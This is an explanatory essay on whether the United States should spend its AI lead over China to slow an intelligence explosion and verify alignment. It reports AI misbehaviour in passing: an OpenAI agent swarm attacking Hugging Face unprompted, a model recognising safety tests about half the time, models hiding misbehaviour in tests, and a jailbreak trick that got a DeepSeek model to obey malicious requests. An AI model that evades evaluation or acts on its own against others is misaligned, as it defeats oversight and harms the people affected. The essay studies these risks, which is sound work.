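# Using a national AI lead as a safety margin during an intelligence explosion

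## What a national AI lead is and how it could serve as a safety margin

A national AI lead is the advantage that one country's AI developers hold over those of every other country. In almost all writing on the subject, the leader is the United States and the nearest follower is China. Some writers on AI strategy propose treating this advantage as a safety margin, meaning time the leader can lose without falling behind.

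The leading country faces a choice once its AI systems have begun to do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and progress speeds up. It can continue at full speed to stay as far ahead as possible, or it can slow down, accept that the follower will close some of the gap, and use the time to check whether its systems do what their developers want.

### The basic terms

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. The argument for expecting one is that AI researchers could greatly outnumber human ones. Human researchers are scarce and take years to train, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI systems) allows. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he published after leaving OpenAI,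 Aschenbrenner (2024) supposes that hundreds of millions of copies could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a single year.

When an intelligence explosion begins is a matter of degree. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its own next generation. In a sequel published on November 30, he describes a broad spectrum of ways AI can contribute to this work (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At one end, models write code for filtering data, which they have done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks AI cannot yet do.

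The takeoff period is the time from AI that automates the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In a worked example from *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takeoff lasts eighteen months if nobody slows down, though the group says it is highly uncertain about the figure. The value of a lead depends a good deal on the length of takeoff, because six months is a third of an eighteen-month takeoff but only a twentieth of a ten-year one.

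Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Verifying alignment means getting good evidence that it does. This is a separate problem because a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could recognise a safety test around half the time. Most of the checking that a slowdown is meant to allow is work on these two problems.

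Pacing, the usual word for the slowdown, means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed. The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given date. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the example of a cap on the compute that companies may use for research. Under such a cap, they would keep selling and using the AI they already have.

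### Four measures of a lead

People use the word "lead" for at least four quantities, which can differ widely. In an invented example, country A's best AI system scores 160 points on an index of ability, and A has been gaining 2 points a month. Country B's best system scores 148. B has an eighth of A's compute and gains 1 point a month through its own work.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
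|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | How long ago the leader was where the follower is now | 6 months |
| Capability gap | How much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same date | 12 points |
| Catch-up time | How long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped | 12 months |
| Compute ratio | The leader's compute divided by the follower's | 8 to 1 |

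Country B is six months behind country A, but it would need twelve months to catch up if A stood still, because B has fewer chips than A used to make the same progress. Calendar lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, while catch-up time depends on how fast the follower will move from now on. A minister in A who hears "six months" might therefore wrongly conclude that A can stand still for only six months before B draws level.

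The capability gap can also grow while the calendar lag stays the same if progress accelerates. Suppose AI speeds up A's research to 10 points a month, and B follows A's path exactly six months behind. Half a year later, the calendar lag is still six months, but the capability gap has grown from 12 points to 60. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote to his proposal that a two-year lead may sound modest but, at the speeds he expects, would mean a huge difference in what the two sides' systems can do.

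Catch-up time can also shrink while the other three stay the same. This happens through diffusion, which covers all the ways a leader's progress reaches a follower: publications, hired staff, bought data, theft, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If diffusion let country B gain 4 points a month, B would catch up in three months. If B's spies stole the files that contain A's best model, B could catch up in days. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could absorb much or all of it overnight in this way.

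The compute ratio is the hardest of the four to convert into a lead in months. Having eight times the chips does not make research eight times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a company with about 3.5 times its rival's compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The ratio also affects how much AI a country can use once it has developed it, which is a separate advantage from developing it earlier.

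Published figures for the real American lead differ partly for these reasons. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind by public release date, and about nine months behind when models that American companies hold back are included. It also cites an estimate that the difference in compute alone should produce a thirteen-month gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* instead compares scores on a commercial index, where the best American model has 65 points and the best Chinese model has 47. None of these figures is a catch-up time, which a leading country would most need to know before slowing down.

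### The spendable margin

Even a known catch-up time overstates what a leader can use. The spendable margin is the part that remains after the leader subtracts the reserve it wants to keep, the time it needs to restart, and the error in its estimate. With a catch-up time of 12 months, 3 months in reserve, 2 to restart and 2 of measurement error, the sum is:

12 − 3 − 2 − 2 = 5 months

The numbers are illustrative, but there is a reason for each deduction. The leader keeps a reserve because it wants to still be ahead when the slowdown ends, perhaps for military reasons. It needs time to restart because it will have moved staff and chips to other work, and a large training run does not reach full speed immediately. It has to allow for error because it can see its rival's published models but can only guess at the rest.

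The margin is very sensitive to the estimated catch-up time because the deductions do not shrink in proportion to the lead. With the same deductions, a catch-up time of 7 months leaves no margin. Two analysts who disagree by five months about how quickly China would catch up may therefore disagree about whether the United States has any room to slow down.

How long the margin lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. In the example above, if country A stops completely, B gains a point a month and A's lead is gone in five months. If A instead slows to half a point a month, B gains only half a point a month, and the lead lasts ten months. At 1 point a month, half its old speed, A would keep its whole lead. These figures overstate how long the lead would last in one respect, because B's research would speed up once B's own systems began to automate it. They may also underestimate the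 lead, because the AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

Whether five months is a lot depends on what the leader needs the time for, and people who favour slowing down have very different delays in mind. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

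### National leads and company leads

So far "the leader" has meant a country, but companies build the systems, and a company may have a much smaller lead than its country does. Suppose the best American company is two years ahead of every foreign rival but only three weeks ahead of the next American one. If it pauses work for two months on its own, it loses first place at home within a month. The country's lead hardly changes, and the world gains little safety, because another American company releases an equally powerful system only three weeks later than the first would have.

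The real situation is similar, though the numbers may differ. After the Chinese company DeepSeek rose to prominence, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States could make models at or near the frontier, as could one in China. According to Rodriguez, every week that one of the American companies holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. So each company may sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first.

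The American lead in compute is also larger between countries than between companies. Parrack puts the national ratio at about 9 to 1. One leading American company's edge over a Chinese counterpart is only the 3.5 to 1 mentioned above, because several American companies share the American total. He takes seriously the objection that China might pool its compute in one project when the United States could not.

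The leading company therefore mostly cannot use a national lead on its own. Either a government or an agreement among the companies has to hold back all the companies near the frontier at once. Such coordination is the second of three steps in Amodei's plan, and he notes that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support.

### From Bostrom to the pacing debate

The idea that a lead can allow for caution predates the present rivalry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a race in which a project that fears being overtaken has reason to cut back on safety. He listed the closeness of the race among the factors that affect how severe this problem becomes. A project well ahead of the field has less to fear and can take more care. Bostrom was writing about projects in general, whether run by a company or a state.

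In June 2024, Aschenbrenner applied the idea to national strategy. He argued that the United States and its allies should hold a "healthy lead" of, say, two years and be ready to "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. With a lead of two months, he argued, they would have no margin and would race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay published in July 2024, objected that his way of talking about AI would help bring about the dangerous world he claimed to be describing.

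For two years, until the events of 2026, this was largely an argument about the future. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being instructed to, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei's essay followed in September. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about future dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He now thought the models had become worth studying. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development, and President Trump pushed back, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel.

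By late autumn, people were debating specific numbers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They thought a year was probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and wanted to use the year to set up a more durable policy.

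### Three positions

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the United States to lead in AI and to use that lead to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner would give up part of the lead to do this, while Amodei would coordinate so that pacing development reduces the lead as little as possible.

Others hold that the United States should never give up any of its lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the country is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in Rodriguez's *China’s AI runs on American chips*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China.

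The third position is that pursuing a lead makes the danger worse, whatever the leader intends to do with it. *Against Aschenbrenner* is an early statement of this view. There is some sign that the follower sees the leader's caution differently than the leader does. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both American camps as trying to contain China, although Qi's newspaper, the *Global Times*, is a state outlet with its own reasons to print that.

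Some people don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Lifland wants the United States to pause immediately and try hard to reach a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States slow down only as much as its lead allows.

Much of the disagreement depends on how long a lead lasts once the leader slows down. If diffusion or a Chinese sprint would erase the lead within weeks, Sacks is right to guard it, however useful the extra time might have been. The disagreement also depends on how much extra months would help, since five months would make little difference if alignment needs ten years. Even a long lead and a tractable alignment problem would not be enough if leaders tend to use their margin to pull further ahead.

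## The case for building a lead and spending part of it on alignment

Aschenbrenner gave this argument its best-known form. He spread it over two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, one about aligning superhuman AI and one about competition with China, and never listed its premises. There are four:

1. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, although the problem is solvable.
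2. Most of the danger falls within the intelligence explosion, which may take less than a year.
3. Countries that go through this period neck and neck will not dare to stop and deal with the danger.
4. A country with a lead of years rather than months can stop for a while and still be ahead.

Together they are his case for a two-year lead that can be partly given up for safety.

### Why a delay would matter most during the explosion

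AI companies steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. Human raters would not know whether the code contained back doors, so they could not train the system to leave them out. For the same reason, developers could not reliably teach the system even a simple rule such as "don't lie".

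He is more optimistic about systems only somewhat smarter than people. For instance, an AI assistant could point a human reviewer to the one suspicious line in a million, and researchers might build lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. He expects millions of copies of these systems, rather than people alone, to do the research needed to align their vastly superhuman successors. People would have to decide at some point that they trusted these systems enough to hand the work over.

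An intelligence explosion leaves very little time for that decision. Engineers usually make a technology safe by finding and fixing small failures before larger ones occur. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in under a year, the first serious failure that developers noticed might already be a catastrophe. Developers might also lose the ability to check AI systems' reasoning by reading it. The first systems to automate AI research may well reason in written English, but Aschenbrenner thinks the systems at the end of the explosion almost certainly will not.

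He describes the evidence developers might have to rely on. A model misbehaved in a test, and they adjusted their procedure until the misbehaviour stopped. Their AI researchers now report that the measurements look good, but nobody really understands why. The developers would have to guess unless they had six months to spare to investigate.

As an alternative to his six-month delay, Aschenbrenner suggests moving a large fraction of compute from making systems more capable to aligning them, which would slow progress without halting it.

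Either way, the leader has to recognise the right moment, and Aschenbrenner doubts it would. He expects companies to stumble into the explosion and make several tenfold gains in effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) before people realise what is happening. A leader that noticed so late might still have most of its lead but would have missed some of the months when a delay was most useful.

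### Why two years and not two months

"A 2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference," Aschenbrenner writes. If the leader delays for six months while the follower keeps up its pace, a 24-month lead shrinks to 18 months, but a two-month lead becomes a four-month deficit.

Aschenbrenner thinks that falling a few months behind could be disastrous, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He compares a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead on its own side. A government that believed this comparison would be very unlikely to let a rival overtake it for the sake of more safety tests, even if it took the risk from its own AI seriously.

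So the argument supports a delay only when the lead is already large. ChinaTalk estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead. If China could catch up in that time, a six-month delay would use up most of the lead. Someone who accepts all four premises today could reasonably conclude that the United States should widen its lead before slowing down.

### Using the lead to bargain

Aschenbrenner also wants to use the lead to bring China to a settlement. He calls the hope for a safety treaty between close rivals "fanciful". Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Each would be tempted to sign the treaty and then race in secret.

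He thinks a treaty on AI between close rivals would be unstable in the same way as a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. Cutting both arsenals to zero would have been far less stable, because a small hidden stockpile would have given the side that cheated an enormous advantage.

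He argues that a commanding American lead would remove the temptation because China would know it could not win. The United States would then offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He models this deal on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which was backed by American military power and gave countries help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for forgoing weapons.

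The two uses of the lead compete, because every month the United States spends on alignment narrows the gap that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate. The offer would also come only once the United States was clearly winning, so it could do little to relieve the pressure before then. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" by China to sabotage Western AI projects, but a losing rival would have the strongest motive for sabotage before the offer arrived.

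### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls for a lead of similar size. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the bad one, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces.

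Anthropic, like Aschenbrenner, argues that in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When a US government testing centre used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern protection against human misuse and provide little evidence about which country would do better at aligning superhuman systems, which nobody has yet had to do.

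Anthropic proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and promotion of American AI abroad. Chips are the priority. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

The paper calls for a lead that gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, and it argues that talks with China on safety will go best while the United States has a large advantage. This is a milder form of Aschenbrenner's bargaining argument, but the paper does not propose slowing down, and the lead in its good scenario only gets longer.

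### Amodei's three steps

Four months later, Amodei, the head of the same company, called for a slowdown, citing the recent acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

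His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents. Banking has a precedent in supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
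3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He lists the evaluators first because companies need a way to know whether their rivals are keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time, which is why he has changed his mind since 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Looking for those dangers in them, he writes, was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can examine real cases and test remedies. Besides alignment, he would use the time for better-run operations, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and more testing, according to The Indian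 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

This is a good reason to think that a pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment research. The pause could still have been useful, because it would have given the public time for debate, which Amodei now counts among the benefits of pacing.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both think time becomes more valuable as dangerous models get closer, but they would use it differently. Aschenbrenner would save most of the lead for one critical delay. Amodei would go more slowly from now on and keep training new models throughout. Since Amodei believes AI has already begun to speed up its own development, they may disagree less about timing than first appears.

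### How far Amodei would let the United States slow down

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's position that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, China could overtake them. Amodei believes that such projects would run the alignment risks American companies were trying to avoid and that, even if they escaped those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

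In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) argues that the United States should enlarge its AI lead over China as well as spend part of it on alignment. He proposes restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping chip smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centers, and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. He thinks these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

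Amodei fears a dangerous swarm within a year, but his measures would take several years to have their full effect. Until then, the United States would have to slow down using roughly its current lead, which is probably shorter than the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain. He could still get the longer delay if Chinese progress slowed along with American progress, or if China agreed to slow down too. He may be counting on something like this, because he writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

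Unlike Aschenbrenner, he would not wait for a decisive advantage before seeking agreements with China. Kumari describes a range of possible deals. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for acute risks, create a global standards body, or limit how fast AI may improve itself. A broad limit on the rate of AI development would be hardest, because each side would gain so much by cheating. Amodei says a deal must be strongly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. Narrow deals partly address Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, since a ban on a few uses could survive some cheating even between close rivals.

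### A slowdown with conditions

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is more hesitant about slowing down. In a report on the July letter from AI company employees, IFP finds evidence that companies are automating AI research but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent Mythos models had started a trend of faster progress, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

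The think tank therefore proposes conditional pacing. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and compute out of that research and into either safety work or new uses for existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

Seven of the report's 23 recommendations concern the lead, which IFP wants to extend to gain "more time and leverage". Several repeat Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation. Others would secure model weights and make sure the country has enough electricity and data centers. IFP also wants the United States to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

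*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presents the same list as measures that governments are unlikely to regret. That claim is easier to make for measures that lengthen the lead than for a slowdown. Better protection against theft, for example, would be useful even if no intelligence explosion came.

### What each version needs to be true

| Proposal | Lead it seeks | Use of the lead | Who would slow AI down |
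|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About 2 years | A delay of perhaps 6 months, then a settlement with China | A government-led project |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Time to set rules, and a stronger position in talks | No slowdown proposed |
| Amodei | Wider over 3 to 5 years | Slower progress, up to the size of the lead | Companies, with government support |
| IFP | Longer than today's | Time and leverage to manage the risks | Companies, in response to incentives |

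All four proposals need a real lead, but not the same kind. A country can delay safely only if it is ahead in the ability to build better AI, and it can bargain only if it is ahead in something its rival fears or wants. Bauschard objects that Amodei does not distinguish between these. He points out that the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI working in more of its factories and vehicles. He thinks the important lead is one that changes what one side can do to the other, such as by allowing a cyberattack that the other cannot detect or repair. If American models were a year ahead on tests without giving the United States such an advantage, it might have time to slow down but not much to bargain with.

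The lead also has to be secure. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought it would be trivial for China to infiltrate American AI companies. If Chinese spies stole an automated AI researcher while the United States was pausing, China could begin its own intelligence explosion from the same point and might finish first by being less cautious. Distillation is a slower leak because it copies only some of a model's abilities. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, and that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless.

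Someone must also have the authority to spend the lead. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging into a national project more or less voluntarily. He did not think company executives should make decisions comparable to launching a military operation. Amodei proposes that companies begin with voluntary standards, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His point has some force, because a limit on progress could protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, warns that key groups may not engage with pacing until the American or Chinese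 government makes it a priority.

Finally, whoever has the authority must be willing to use it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has since unilaterally let in evaluators, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development. A national slowdown would probably need the support of President Trump, who described calls for his administration to step in as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS.

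The argument for the lead may make leaders less willing to spend it. Its supporters justify staying ahead by emphasising how dangerous it would be for China to catch up. A president who has heard for years that a few months could decide the balance of power will find it hard to give up six months because of an ambiguous test result. IFP's thresholds could help, because experts would settle what counts as too dangerous before anyone knew what they would lose by stopping. Aschenbrenner similarly wants developers to define their red lines ahead of time and drop them only if absolutely necessary. But in a close race, the people in charge might well decide that dropping them was necessary.

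## The case for keeping the lead and not slowing down

Many opponents of a slowdown want the United States to lead in AI for the same reasons as Aschenbrenner and Amodei, but they think the country would risk a great deal for very little if it used any of that lead to gain time.

### The administration's position

The most powerful of these opponents is President Trump. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, reporters asked Trump whether the AI industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He accepted that the government "can put guardrails" on AI but said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the risks. He also thought that winning would help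 address those risks, according to the Associated Press story *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

The next day he wrote that the United States was "leading, by a lot, every other country" and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose." Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was milder. He wanted to regulate "smartly", but so many leading AI companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. In posts quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he also said that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission.

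In January, the Department of War wrote in a strategy memo on military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said "Speed wins" and now counts barriers to testing and evaluation among the "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, so it does not settle how quickly companies should develop it.

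The administration opposes slowing the whole field, but it accepts some restraints and will hold back a particular model it considers dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the memo requires military AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

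Congress may want more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that members of both parties formed a House caucus to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. But the new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

No single author sets out the whole case against slowing down, but its parts are consistent with each other. The United States leads by months, though nobody knows how many. If China took the lead, the United States might never get it back. Chinese developers would be less careful with the most powerful systems, and Americans would lack the best AI for defending themselves. Delay would also add little safety, because people learn to make AI safe by building and using it.

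### A short lead of uncertain length

Amodei himself says that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his plan. Test scores can also make the lead look larger than it is in practice. Kumari cites data showing that some Chinese models can do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. But American models still lead on the hardest tasks, which probably include AI research, so the data are better evidence of who will win customers than of who will automate AI research first.

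An estimate of a country's lead can be too low as well as too high. Suppose a president's advisers estimate a lead of nine months, give or take four, and the country stops for six while China keeps up its pace. The country could end up anywhere from seven months ahead to one month behind. The uncertainty is a reason for speed only if being a month behind would do more harm than the extra months of caution would do good.

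Trump's claim that the US is leading "by a lot" is in tension with this part of the argument. He could reply that the lead is large because the country has never slowed down, but a country with a large lead could still slow down briefly and stay ahead.

Some opponents also treat any safety rule as a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the leading state and federal proposals of the time, which mostly required companies to publish safety plans and test for catastrophic abilities, would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model. Stricter rules later might add another 1 percent. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the two increases together would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

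That is a good answer to people who oppose disclosure laws on competitive grounds. It doesn't help Amodei much, because he now wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop its successors. That wait could use up a noticeable part of a nine-month lead.

### Whether a lost lead could be regained

The argument that a lost lead is gone for good rests on three possible mechanisms, and they are not equally convincing.

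One argument for keeping the lead is that an intelligence explosion would compound it, since the country with the better systems would also improve them faster. Anthropic expects this to favour the United States, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms and a "durable lead". If China got ahead, the same process could work in its favour.

At first, America's advantage in compute would limit the damage from a pause. If a Chinese company drew slightly ahead during the pause, its American rival could use its extra chips to resume work at nearly twice the Chinese company's speed, by Parrack's estimate, and soon retake the lead. To stay ahead, the Chinese company would need AI that sped up its research nearly twice as much as American AI sped up its rival's. That would take a large lead today, but late in a takeoff a lead of a few weeks might be enough.

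A state could also use force to keep its lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. He fears that an authoritarian state could use it for world conquest and total control at home. A state with that much power could also stop others from catching up, for instance by disabling their data centers. Anthropic writes that dictatorships have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this dependence. If so, both the regime and its lead might be permanent.

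The third is commercial lock-in. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by creating the open-weight model (which anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, since nobody can recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. He says China already leads in open-weight models, and that Qwen, a Chinese one, had three billion downloads in six months. But a company can replace a free model fairly easily when a better one appears. Leavy's complaint is also more about rules for releasing models than about the pace of research.

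Of the three, compounding and force are serious dangers, but mainly once AI is far more capable than it is now. The United States could probably recover if China drew level in 2027 with systems that still needed human researchers, but perhaps not if China drew level in the last weeks of a takeoff. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to save a six-month delay for the middle of the intelligence explosion, when being overtaken would be harder to undo. The objection applies less to Amodei's proposal to slow down from now on.

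### A less careful rival

Anthropic's figures on how readily DeepSeek's model obeyed malicious requests fit a wider pattern. None of the 13 top Chinese companies Anthropic looked at had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused such requests far less often than American models. Chinese companies also often publish the weights of such models, which lets users remove whatever safeguards exist. The Chinese government has also rejected a slowdown, according to The Straits Times.

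Anthropic competes with these companies, and this evidence only concerns misuse. The American record on loss of control is hardly reassuring, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Even if American developers are more careful, the argument supports an American lead only while they stay that way. A country that cuts its testing to match its rival's speed gives up the care that was supposed to make its victory safer. Other reasons to prefer an American victory would remain, such as China's use of AI for censorship and repression, but they are unrelated to alignment.

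### Defending the country

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent. On this view, the United States should not slow down to wait for proper laws.

The best recent evidence for this argument comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had developed such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

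This shows the value of having a powerful model first. But the partners benefited because Anthropic limited access to the model while they repaired their software. A slower release can therefore be part of a good defence. Slower training would delay the next such tool, but American defenders would still get it before Chinese attackers as long as the United States kept some of its lead. Defence is a good reason for the leader to keep part of its lead in reserve, and how much it needs depends on how long repairs take.

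### Learning by building

The remaining claim is that delay does little for safety. Ordinary use exposes AI to situations no tester thought of, and developers can fix only the failures they have seen. A critic of slowing down could apply Amodei's argument against a pause in 2023 to today's models and say that stopping now would leave researchers studying systems that lack the abilities they most need to understand.

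This objection is strong against a complete stop but weaker against pacing, because developers would still build each more capable generation and would have longer to study it before the next. They could also keep learning from customers if the government limited only research.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) agrees that some experiments with new technology have to fail. He thinks the small AI accidents seen so far could be a good sign, because they show that people are learning. But accidents also do harm, and companies may not be ready for them. He cites a survey of firms already using AI in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. He also cites Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another and which leave little time to notice and correct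 errors. An intelligence explosion would leave even less time to do so.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies already have strong incentives to make AI safe. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay an AI agent over safety concerns, without demanding that rivals do the same. Sacks notes that a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims. These incentives work for accidents that a company could survive and pay for, but they are weakest for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

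### What counts as winning

Jackson also questions what it means to win. He describes five races: to develop advanced AI, adopt it across the economy, dominate the global market for it, use it for military power, and avoid a large-scale disaster. A country's gain is the benefit of AI minus the harm from AI accidents, added up over many years.

Suppose country A deploys advanced AI a year before country B. Once it deploys, each country gains 100 billion dollars a year from the AI, but A loses 60 billion a year to accidents and B only 20 billion. After one year A is 40 billion ahead. After two years they are level, and from then on B is increasingly ahead.

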